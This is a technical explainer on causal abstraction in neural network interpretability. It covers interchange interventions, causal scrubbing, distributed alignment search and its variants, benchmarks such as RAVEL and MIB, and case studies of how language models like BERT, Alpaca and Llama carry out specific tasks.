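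Researchers also test only a sample of pairs. A computer can test all million ordered pairs of the adder's 1,000 inputs, but the number of sentences a language model could be given is unlimited. When Geiger and colleagues tested BERT on logical inference in 2021, they took 1,000 examples and ran every ordered pair. They then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap between two members, in either direction, gave the predicted answer, rather than averaging the results. On that group, the equation holds exactly for the variable tested. The groups were much larger for BERT than for an older type of network that had done badly on the task. An average such as IIA does not distinguish between a network that fails on scattered inputs and one that follows the algorithm on most kinds of input but does not follow it on the rest.

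Most experiments compare only the final output, although the equation covers every variable. For an algorithm with one intermediate variable, such as the adder, comparing the output is enough, because if the outputs match for every pair of inputs, S also has a consistent meaning at the site.

A hypothesis with more variables can contain steps that the network never performs. Suppose a researcher adds a variable R to the adding algorithm. R records whether S is even, but the algorithm never uses it to compute the output. The researcher then aligns R with a site that has no effect on the network's output. Swapping R or the site leaves both outputs unchanged, so every test of R succeeds, even if the site holds no information about S. To catch this, the researcher would have to check that R can be read from the site and that the value there changes with S.

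Tests that change one variable at a time can also support the wrong algorithm. For example, a network might compute the same yes-or-no value three times and use the majority to determine its output. Changing only one copy never changes the output, so these tests would support an algorithm in which none of the copies affects it. Changing two copies together would refute that algorithm.

### What a perfect score establishes

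Suppose 500 swaps at one site all give the output that the adding algorithm predicts. This shows that, on those 500 pairs, the network behaved as if the site carried a+b. It also rules out every rival explanation that predicted a different output for at least one pair. So the strength of the result depends heavily on which rival explanations the pairs could have ruled out.

A perfect score on a sample does not guarantee that the next pair will match, and the possible failure rate depends on sampling error. The result also may not hold for kinds of input that the sample left out, such as numbers above 10.

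Even a perfect score on every possible pair would not rule out every alternative. The site might store 2(a+b) or 20 − (a+b), with later layers converting it back, or it might store a and b separately, as the toy network does. All of these alternatives predict the same results when the whole site is swapped. The first two differ from a+b only in how they encode the same information, which seldom matters. The third could matter a great deal to someone who wants to know where the network does the addition.

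The score is also weaker evidence if the researcher searched for the site after seeing the results of the swaps. A search that can transform the activations in any way can find a match for almost any algorithm.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes one variable and checks that the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes everything that should make no difference and checks that the output stays the same. The researcher again starts with an algorithm and pairs its variables with parts of the network. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the procedure then works backwards from the output:

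1. Where a connection should be irrelevant according to the hypothesis, replace its signal with the signal from a randomly chosen input.
2. Where connections feed into one of the algorithm's variables, replace their signals with those from another random input on which that variable has the same value.
3. Do the same for the components that produced these signals, and continue until the procedure reaches the input.

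In the adder, the base input (1, 2, 3) and the input (2, 1, 9) both have S = 3. If a site carries a+b, copying its activations from the run on the second input into the run on the first should leave the output at 6. If the site carries b+c instead, the output becomes 1 + 1 + 9 = 11, and the hypothesis that it carries a+b fails.

Because causal scrubbing replaces signals throughout the network, it can expose mistakes about the parts that a hypothesis leaves out. Consider a network with these three units:

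- h = a + b
- u = c + a
- v = −a

The output is their sum. Swapping h gives the predicted result for every pair of inputs, because v cancels the extra a in u. Suppose the researcher also believes that v is irrelevant. An interchange intervention on h leaves v unchanged, so it cannot show that this belief is wrong. The formal definition does not rule out the belief either, since v belongs to the leftover part. Causal scrubbing can reveal the error because it replaces v with its value from a random input. If a is 5 in that input, v becomes −5 and the output on (1, 2, 3) falls from 6 to 2.

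Causal scrubbing, on the other hand, never gives a variable a new value, so it cannot check what would happen if S were different. It uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs can stand in for one another. If a hypothesis claims that every part of the network carries the whole input and that every connection matters, only the base can stand in for itself. Nothing changes, so the hypothesis passes whatever the network does. A single swap could refute it. Copying a site from (4, 5, 6) should turn the output into 15 if the site carries the whole input, but gives 12 if it carries only a+b.

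| False claim | Formal definition | Interchange interventions, comparing outputs | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site carries a+b, though it carries b+c | fails | fails | fails |
| Every site carries the whole input, though one carries only a+b | fails | fails | passes |
| v is irrelevant, though it cancels part of u | passes | passes | fails |
| A site with no effect records whether a+b is even | fails | passes | passes |

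Causal scrubbing compares the network's average performance before and after the replacements, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out, whereas IIA checks each swap separately. Causal scrubbing can also be much slower, because it chooses random inputs separately for every path from the output back to the input, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the algorithm.

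### Circuits in the language of causal abstraction

Circuit analysis fits the same equation. Geiger and colleagues describe it with an algorithm of three variables: an input X, a switch Z and an output Y. Normally Z is 0, and Y is whatever the full network outputs. Setting Z to 1 corresponds to ablating every connection outside the circuit. Y should then be the answer the behaviour requires, such as "Mary" for the sentence about Mary and John. This algorithm is an abstraction of the network exactly when the circuit preserves the behaviour by itself. The 87% that Wang and colleagues measured for their indirect-object circuit comes from a graded version of the same test.

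Many of the experiments used to find circuits are interchange interventions too. To trace how earlier heads influence later ones, Wang and colleagues computed the value a later head would have if only the earlier head had processed a different sentence, then copied that value into the original run. Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention, because the copied value comes from a run that already contains an interchange intervention.

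Even ordinary testing of a network's answers counts as causal abstraction, with an algorithm that links the input directly to the output. Because so much qualifies, calling an algorithm an abstraction of a network is not very informative without naming the algorithm's variables and the interventions tested. Zhang makes the related criticism that the theory has so far mainly formalised existing methods.

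Circuit analysis and the direct test of an algorithm therefore check the same kind of relation, but for different algorithms. The three-variable algorithm for the indirect-object circuit has a switch but no variable for the repeated name, so we can't use it to state the claim that the heads find "Mary" by dropping "John".

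## How is a variable located inside a network?

To run an interchange intervention, a researcher has to choose which activations to copy. The hypothesised algorithm includes a variable, such as the repeated name, but does not specify where a network might store it. Copying the whole vector at a site often copies too much, because one vector can carry several variables. Copying single neurons (here, single numbers in an activation vector) fails when the network spreads a variable over many of them.

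### Why swapping single neurons can fail

Suppose a network stores two variables, x and y, in two neurons:

- n₁ = (x + y)/√2
- n₂ = (x − y)/√2

Later layers can recover both variables, since x = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and y = (n₁ − n₂)/√2. Let the base input have x = 1 and y = 0, and the source input x = 0 and y = 1. We want to replace x in the base run with its value from the source run, without changing y.

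| | n₁ | n₂ | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Source | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Base after swapping n₁ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Base after swapping n₂ | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Base after swapping along the x direction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping n₁ changes nothing, and swapping n₂ changes both variables. With other inputs, swapping a neuron can produce values that appeared in neither run. For example, if the source has x = 0 and y = 0, copying its n₁ gives x = ½ and y = −½.

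The last row of the table uses a direction instead of a neuron. Let u = (1/√2, 1/√2). Multiplying each neuron's value by the matching entry of u and adding the results gives x, which is 1 in the base run and 0 in the source run. To replace the 1 with 0, we subtract u from the base vector, which leaves both neurons at 0. Now x is 0, as in the source, and y is still 0, as in the base.

A researcher who tests only individual neurons may reject a correct algorithm. Most causal abstraction experiments before 2023 ran this risk. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a tiny network that correctly computes "p and q" for every input. The network codes true as 1 and false as 0, rotates the two inputs by 20° to get h₁ and h₂, and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose we run it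 on (false, true) but replace h₁ with its value from a run on (true, true). If h₁ represented p, the output would become "true", but the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". If we instead undo the rotation before the swap and reapply it afterwards, the network outputs "true".

### Distributed alignment search

In these toy networks we could work out the right directions from the formulas. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn them in a trained network. DAS looks for a rotation of the activation vector after which a few coordinates carry the variable:

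1. Choose a site, where the activations form a vector h of d numbers, and choose how many coordinates, k, the variable may occupy.
2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to compute the output that each swap should produce.
3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each vector by a matrix R, which starts out random.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
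5. Rotate the result back and let the network finish the base run.
6. Compute a loss that measures how far the network's output is from the predicted one.
7. Adjust R slightly to reduce the loss, then repeat from step 3 with other pairs. The network's weights never change.
8. Freeze R and measure IIA on new pairs.

R is an orthogonal matrix, which means that it preserves lengths and angles and that its transpose, Rᵀ, reverses it. Write b for the base input, s for the source input, and m for a list of d numbers with 1 in the first k places and 0 elsewhere. The vector after the swap is

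h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ R h(b) + m ∘ R h(s)],

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The loss is

L(R) = Σ CE(N(b; h ← h′), A(b; S ← S(s))),

summed over the training pairs. As before, N is the network, A the algorithm and S the variable. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the predicted output a high probability.

If an algorithm has two variables, each gets its own block of coordinates, and each block can take its values from a different source input. In the example with n₁ and n₂, x needs only one coordinate, and a successful search would find u.

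Gradient descent makes this search practical. Geiger and colleagues estimated that trying every set of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. DAS took a little over eight minutes. But DAS can get stuck on a poor rotation, so they ran it from three random starting points and kept the best result. A low score might therefore mean that the search failed rather than that the variable is absent.

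### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the four-shape task from the previous section. Psychologists call this task hierarchical equality, and its answer is "true" if both pairs of objects match or if neither does. The researchers replaced the shapes with random vectors, and a three-layer feed-forward network learned to answer perfectly, even for vectors it had not seen in training.

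The researchers compared three algorithms, all of which solve the task:

- **Both relations:** work out whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compare the two results.
- **Left relation:** work out whether the left pair matches, and do everything else in one final step.
- **First object:** store the first object, and do everything else in one final step.

The table gives IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer, using 8 coordinates for each variable. About half of the swaps would succeed by chance. The last row comes from a search over blocks of neighbouring neurons, without rotation.

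| Algorithm and search method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations, DAS | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left relation, DAS | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| First object, DAS | 52% | 53% | 51% |
| Both relations, blocks of neurons | 60% | 56% | 52% |

In layer 1, the network behaves as if it has computed both relations, and a search limited to neurons would have missed this almost entirely. Even a single coordinate per relation gave 88%. By layer 3, the network has probably combined the relations into its answer, so an intervention can't change one of them separately.

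These scores come from the same pairs used to train the rotation, but a matrix with 256 entries is very unlikely to have memorised 640,000 pairs. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It failed to raise IIA in small networks but succeeded when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

A site might score well for the left relation because it stores the two objects separately, as the toy adder stored a and b without adding them. To check, the researchers froze the rotation and trained a second one within the coordinates it had found, looking for the first object. This search scored 51%, so the site seems to store the relation but not the first object.

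In BERT, the same check gave the opposite result. Geiger and colleagues had trained the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. At layer 9, DAS found coordinates with an IIA of 100% that seemed to record whether one word implies the other, as "taxi" implies "car". But a search inside those coordinates for the identity of one of the words scored 98%. BERT was apparently storing the two words there, and later layers could work out the relation from them.

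### Variants of the search

DAS still requires the researcher to choose k and the site. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, checking every possible k would take 1,024 separate searches. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step so that they could study Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their method, Boundless DAS, learns k along with the rotation. It replaces the 0s and 1s in m with weights that fall gradually from 1 to 0. For a single variable, the weight of coordinate i is roughly

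mᵢ = sigmoid((c − i)/β),

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, c is a boundary that the search learns, and β sets how gradual the fall is. During training, β shrinks towards zero, so each coordinate ends up almost entirely inside or outside the variable's block. For the final test, the researchers round the weights to 0 or 1. They still had to run the search separately at different layers and token positions.

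HyperDAS, a 2025 method, automates part of the search for the site. It trains a second network to pick both the token positions where the model represents a given concept and the directions to swap there.

Other methods skip the rotation and choose from a fixed set of candidates. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns which neurons to swap. Researchers can also apply it to the output of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, or to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that learns to express each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers don't have to specify an algorithm before training an SAE, so training one might reveal variables they hadn't thought of. However, an SAE usually reconstructs the vector imperfectly, and swapping its features can introduce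 that error into the run.

| Method | What the search learns | What the researcher chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | which neurons to swap | site, and the groups of neurons to try |
| DBM | which neurons, components or SAE features to swap | site and candidates |
| DAS | the directions | site and number of directions |
| Boundless DAS | the directions and their number | site |
| HyperDAS | the directions and the token position | layer |

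### RAVEL: changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

The original form of DAS selects a subspace for changing the variable of interest, regardless of what else it changes. Suppose a researcher is looking for the part of a vector that encodes which continent Paris is on. If swapping in the values from Tokyo's vector changes the model's answer from "Europe" to "Asia", the subspace might encode only the continent or all the information the model stores about the city.

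*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that separates these cases. It covers nearly 7,000 cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude. To test a proposed continent feature, the researchers copy it from a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" into two kinds of prompt. The model should then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

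The benchmark turns this into two scores for a feature that supposedly carries attribute A:

- **Cause** is the share of swaps that change the answer to the source's value when the prompt asks about A.
- **Iso** is the share of swaps that leave the answer unchanged when the prompt asks about another attribute, averaged over those attributes.

The overall score, Disentangle, is the average of Cause and Iso. Giving a feature more dimensions generally raises Cause and lowers Iso, so a method can't score well just by swapping more of the vector.

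Huang and colleagues also created multi-task DAS, which trains for both goals. If there are q other attributes, its loss is

L = L_Cause + (1/q) Σ L_Iso,

where each L_Iso penalises the rotation for changing one of them. They tested it on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, at the last token of each entity's name. The table shows the Disentangle score at each method's best layer, averaged over the types of entity. In one test, the entities were new to the method; in the other, the prompt templates were.

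| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DBM on neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DBM | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The four methods that did best on new entities were all trained on swaps with known correct outputs. The SAE was at a disadvantage here because Huang and colleagues chose its features with a classifier, which selects features that predict an attribute rather than features that affect the answer.

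Training and testing on different entities also mattered, because in early layers the country features that multi-task DAS found did not work for new cities. From layer 8 on, they transferred better. Between layers 8 and 16, Iso rose from about 0.5 to 0.8, so the country became easier to change without changing other attributes.

Some pairs of attributes remained hard to separate, notably country and language, and latitude and longitude, while language and continent were easier. All five supervised methods had difficulty with the same pairs, which suggests that these attributes are linked within Llama 2 itself. But every method searched only the last token of the name, and the attributes might be more separate elsewhere in the model.

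### MIB: comparing methods across tasks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a broader benchmark with one track for finding circuits and another for locating causal variables. The causal-variable track includes the country, continent and language of cities from RAVEL, along with four other tasks:

- **Simple multiple choice:** questions about the colour of an object, with the answer given in the prompt. The algorithm finds the position of the correct option, then looks up its letter.
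- **School science questions:** the same algorithm, applied to the easier questions in a test called ARC.
- **Two-digit addition:** the variable is the 1 that people carry from the units to the tens.
- **Indirect objects:** the variables are the identity and position of the repeated name.

For multiple choice, some source prompts change both the order of the options and their letters. Suppose the correct option is fourth in the base, with letters A to D, and second in the source, with letters P to S. The model should output B, the base's second letter, if a swap transfers the position, and Q if it transfers the letter. For addition, copying the carry from 30 + 47, where it is 0, into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

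Mueller and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. DAS usually performed best. SAE features did no better overall than plain neurons, even though DBM selected both using the same swaps. SAEs' poor result on RAVEL therefore probably wasn't due only to how Huang and colleagues picked the features.

On the indirect-object task, the benchmark measures the squared error in the model's preference for one name over the other. DAS had a smaller lead on this task. For the repeated name's identity, its error was 2.19, compared with 2.18 for PCA with a mask and 2.67 for swapping whole attention heads.

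*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported new scores on test data hidden from the competitors. One team entered two extensions of DAS that add a non-linear step to its training. The table shows IIA for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. A dash means the team submitted no result.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Option position | Option letter | Carry |
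|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 35 (45) |
| DBM on neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 47 (58) |
| DBM on PCA | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 37 (56) |
| DBM on SAE features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 38 (55) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 54 (65) |
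| DAS with a simple non-linear step | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) | – | – | 53 (65) |
| DAS with a small non-linear network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) | 81 (94) | 95 (100) | – |

The extensions gained 8 to 12 points on the city attributes, much less on multiple choice, and nothing on the carry. Arad and colleagues acknowledge that these gains need further checks, because a flexible non-linear map may find variables that the model does not use.

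Reporting only the best layer can make a method look better than it is. For the option letter, swapping the whole vector reaches 100%, because at some layer the last token already holds the answer and little else that matters. The same method does much worse on the option's position, which shares its vector with the letter in many layers.

DAS also trains on almost the same quantity that the benchmark measures, so its lead over PCA is unsurprising. Its lead over DBM on neurons is more informative because both methods learn from the same kind of swap, but only DAS can use any direction. This lead supports the idea that variables in these models often span multiple neurons.

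The low scores for the carry have several possible explanations. Llama may not carry a 1 when it adds, it may represent the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate, or it may keep the carry at a token the researchers didn't search. Gemma's scores were no better than chance, perhaps because its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, while Llama's keeps a two-digit number as one token. Nobody knows the true algorithm in these models, so the benchmark can rank the methods but can't show which of these explanations is right.

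### Networks with a known algorithm

One remedy is to build a network that is certain to follow a known algorithm, then test whether a method finds that algorithm. For small tasks, a researcher can set the weights by hand. Geiger does this for hierarchical equality in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*. Four neurons in the first layer hold the differences between the left two objects, and four others hold the differences between the right two. Swapping either group gives the predicted answer every time, without any rotation.

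Networks with handmade weights look very different from trained ones. Interchange intervention training (IIT), from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022), produces a known algorithm by ordinary training instead. It uses essentially the same loss as DAS but reverses what stays fixed. The researcher decides in advance which part of the network should carry each variable, and gradient descent changes the network's weights θ:

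L(θ) = Σ Loss(N_θ(b; h ← h(s)), A(b; S ← S(s))).

If this loss reaches zero on every pair of inputs, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

A small example shows what the training corrects. Take a network that computes "p and q" with two units,

- h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q
- h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q,

and outputs "true" if their sum is above 1. On (true, true) the sum is 1.05, so the answer is right, but only because each unit gets a little help from the other's input. Copy h₁ from a run on (true, false) into a run on (false, true), and the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. The network outputs "false" where the algorithm predicts "true". Across both variables and all pairs of inputs, 26 of 32 swaps succeed, an IIA of 81.25%. After one training update on a failed swap, all 32 succeed.

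IIT can also improve a network's answers. In one image task, a handwritten digit indicates which of three other digits to report. On combinations that the training set left out, a network trained in the usual way got 0% right and one trained with IIT got 94%. Adding recombined images to the training set, without IIT, achieved 91%.

IIT has a weakness when used to test interpretability methods. It never swaps the parts of the network that belong to no variable, so these can still influence the output, like the unit v that the interchange interventions in the previous section missed. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found such influence in IIT-trained networks with an IIA of 100%. They added another loss that penalises the network if swapping an unassigned part changes its answer. They used this stricter training to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers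 with known circuits. One performs a simplified version of the indirect-object task, and the others follow short computer programs.

Known circuits can settle comparisons between methods that hand-built circuits leave open. Conmy and colleagues had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep. On 16 InterpBench models, whose circuits are known, ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing at identifying the true connections, and about as good as EAP-IG. But the ground truth is not perfect, because when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the supposed circuits also affected the output.

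InterpBench does not yet provide the same check for DAS. It assigns variables to whole attention heads and MLPs, so DAS has no planted direction to recover. Its models are tiny and each performs only one task, whereas a language model must represent many variables in the same vector. Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks to keep variables in chosen subspaces. Researchers could then test whether DAS recovers the planted directions, and whether it also gives a high IIA for an algorithm that the network does not follow.

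## What have these tests shown about language models?

To find out which algorithm a trained language model uses, researchers compare how well several candidates predict the results of swaps. One candidate has made clearly better predictions than the others on some tasks, while on other tasks the models seem to combine several algorithms.

### Logical inference in BERT (2021)

Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI). Each question is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Every sentence follows the same template, as in "every silly professor sells not every book".

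The hypothesised algorithm works up a tree. It compares the matching words in two sentences, then uses the results to work out how the phrases and finally the whole sentences relate. For the pair "every baker eats some bread" and "every happy baker eats some bread", it answers "entailment" because "baker" is broader than "happy baker", so a claim about every baker covers the happy ones. It also answers "entailment" for "some angry baker sells some book" and "some baker sells some book", where "angry baker" is narrower than "baker". Copying this narrower-to-broader relation into the bread pair changes the algorithm's answer to "neutral", because a claim about every member of a narrow group may not hold for every member of a broader one. To pass the test, BERT must also switch to "neutral", although it answers "entailment" to both pairs on their own.

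The researchers tested one relation at a time in 11 of BERT's layers, at the tokens of the relevant phrases and at the special tokens that mark the start and end of a sentence. Their score was the size of the largest group of examples on which every swap worked, rather than IIA. BERT had sizeable groups for almost every relation in the tree. For the relation between the object phrases, the best site was in layer 4, at the adjective in the first sentence. The older network, an LSTM, had much smaller groups and answered only 46% of the test questions correctly, compared with 88.5% for BERT.

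BERT's training makes this result less surprising. For each pair of sentences, the researchers had also trained it on the matching pairs of phrases, labelled with the correct relation. Without these extra examples, its accuracy fell to about 55%. BERT had thus been trained to compute the variables that the experiment later found, although the LSTM received the same training and did not learn the task. The study also compared networks rather than rival algorithms, so another algorithm might have explained BERT's answers as well or better.

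### Price ranges in Alpaca (2023)

Wu and colleagues did compare rival algorithms, in a model that had received no training on their task. They asked Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay in a given range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars. Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly. The researchers wrote down four algorithms, each of which would always be right:

- **Lower bound:** check whether the amount is above the lower bound, and do everything else in one final step.
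- **Both bounds:** check the amount against each bound, and say yes if it passes both checks.
- **Midpoint:** find the middle of the range, and say yes if the amount is no further from it than half the range's width.
- **Whole range:** store the two bounds together, and compare the amount with them at the end.

Suppose the base prompt asks about 3.00 dollars and a range of 2.00 to 6.00, and the source prompt asks about 8.00 dollars and a range of 4.00 to 9.00. The answer to both is "yes". If a site carries the result of a check against a bound, the swap replaces one passed check with another and the answer stays "yes". If the site carries the midpoint, the new midpoint is 6.50. The base amount differs from it by 3.50, more than half the width of the base range, so the answer becomes "no". If the site carries the whole range, the answer also becomes "no", because 3.00 is not between 4.00 and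 9.00.

The researchers ran Boundless DAS in seven layers, at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. The table shows the highest IIA at any site, next to the approximate score for a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 90% | 50% |
| Both bounds | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint | 70% | 60% |
| Whole range | 72% | 60% |

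The two successful algorithms are compatible, since the lower-bound algorithm leaves the other check unspecified. The midpoint and whole-range algorithms scored only slightly better than a random rotation. This is good evidence against them, but not proof, because the search might have missed a variable that Alpaca stores in a non-linear form.

Transfer tests gave further evidence that the model checks the amount against the bounds. A rotation trained only on the range 5.49 to 8.49 reached an IIA of 94%, and it scored 95% on the range 2.51 to 5.51 without further training. We would expect this if the site records whether the amount passed the check, regardless of the bound. Rotations also kept an IIA of 83% when irrelevant text came before the instructions, and when the instructions asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

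Wu and colleagues did not need to know which attention heads read the bounds or how Alpaca compares two decimal numbers, and their result leaves both questions open.

### Tracking what characters believe

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests a hypothesised algorithm with more steps. The researchers wrote simple stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The correct answer to "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" is "coffee". The answer to the same question about Bob is "unknown", unless the story says that Bob could see what Carla did.

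According to their hypothesis, the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance. With each drink, it stores the numbers of the matching character and container. When the question arrives, the model uses the numbers for Carla and the cup to look up the drink's number, 2, and then uses this number to fetch the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these steps a lookback.

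A simpler possibility is that the last token of the prompt receives the word directly. To distinguish the two, the researchers used source stories with the order reversed and new drinks. For example, Carla might first fill the cup with tea, and Bob might then fill the bottle with water. The answer to the same question is then "tea", and the drink's number is 1. The researchers copied the last token's activations from the source run into the base run. The model should answer "tea" if those activations hold the word, or "beer", the first drink in the base story, if they hold the number. "Beer" is the wrong answer in both stories.

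In Llama 3 70B, swaps between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced the answer that corresponds to "beer". After layer 56, all 80 swaps produced the one that corresponds to "tea". The model therefore seems to hold the drink's number first and fetch the word between layers 52 and 56.

Testing the earlier steps required more elaborate swaps. Swapping activations at the character and container tokens did not change the answer. The algorithm predicts this, because the swap changes both the numbers stored with each drink and the numbers the model looks up, so they still match. But when the researchers also held the drink tokens' activations at their original values, swaps in layers 20 to 34 made the model name the other drink.

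They were less able to explain how the model uses a sentence saying that one character can see the other. Swaps showed that the sentence affects the answer through another lookback, which probably retrieves the number of the character being watched. The experiment could not confirm this because each story had only two characters.

All 80 pairs came from stories that the model answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues could work out the order of the steps from the tokens and layers where swaps succeeded, without first listing the attention heads that carry out each lookback.

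### Finding one fact in a long list

Looking up a fact by its position works well in a story with two characters. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested it on lists of up to 20 facts. A short base input would be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" They compared three algorithms:

- **Positional:** remember that Tim comes fourth, and fetch the fourth item.
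- **Lexical:** remember the name "Tim", and fetch the item next to it.
- **Reflexive:** keep a pointer that leads directly to the word "tea".

The matching source input is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" After a swap at the last token, each algorithm predicts a different answer.

| What the last token carries | Value in the source run | Answer after the swap |
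|---|---|---|
| nothing relevant | – | tea |
| position | second | jam |
| name | Ann | ale |
| pointer to the answer | pie | pie |

The result would also be "pie" if the last token already held the finished answer. To distinguish this case from the reflexive algorithm, the researchers replaced "pie" in the source with "cod", which is not in the base input. A pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to there, but a finished answer would still come out as "cod". In Gemma 2 2B, swapping at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer did not produce the new word, but swapping one layer later did. The earlier layer therefore seems to hold a pointer.

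With 20 facts, the positional algorithm predicted the model's answer well at the beginning and end of the list, but only about 20% of the time in the middle. Many of the other answers came from facts close to the predicted position, so the model seems to represent position only roughly in the middle of a list. Earlier studies that supported the positional algorithm used lists of two or three facts, where almost every fact is first or last.

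In the middle of the list, the lexical and reflexive algorithms explained many of the remaining answers. Their shares depended on the word order within each fact. A transformer processes text from left to right, so when it reaches "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it cannot yet store "tea" there. It therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name with "tea" attached, and the reflexive algorithm predicted more of the answers to such questions. The lexical algorithm predicted more when the question asked for the last word of a fact.

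Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three into one causal model. After a swap, let p, l and r be the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive algorithms pick out. The score for the item at place i is

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · 1[i = l] + w₃ · 1[i = r].

N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to the results of earlier swaps, letting w₂ and w₃ vary with the position in the list.

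Jensen–Shannon similarity measures how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual ones. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. On new combinations of places, the combined model scored 0.95. The positional algorithm alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability. The 0.95 is based on probabilities averaged over 150 swaps for each combination, so it does not mean that the combined model predicts 95% of individual answers.

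The mixture of algorithms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers put 10,000 tokens of unrelated sentences between the facts, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first fact.

### Choosing a pronoun

A mixture may also explain mistakes. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied short passages about two people. In one, the first sentence uses "they" for a technician, the second uses "she" for a customer, and the last is about the technician again, with a blank for the pronoun. A model that tracks the technician's pronoun should write "they", one that repeats the latest pronoun would write "she", and one that relies on a stereotype about technicians would write "he".

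The researchers ran Boundless DAS for all three algorithms. The table shows the IIA at the best layer for each.

| Model | Technician's pronoun | Latest pronoun | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 78% | 74% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 78% | 78% | 60% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 94% | 64% | 67% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 62% | 72% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 76% | 84% |

These scores do not show which algorithm the model uses, partly because two of the algorithms often predict the same pronoun. The researchers therefore built three sets of 14,400 examples, each intended to isolate one algorithm, but the sets did not always do so. On the set meant to isolate the technician's pronoun, all three algorithms scored at least 93% in Qwen2.5 7B. When the researchers applied each trained rotation to the other sets, the directions for the latest pronoun behaved differently from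 the other two, but the directions for the technician's pronoun and the stereotype overlapped.

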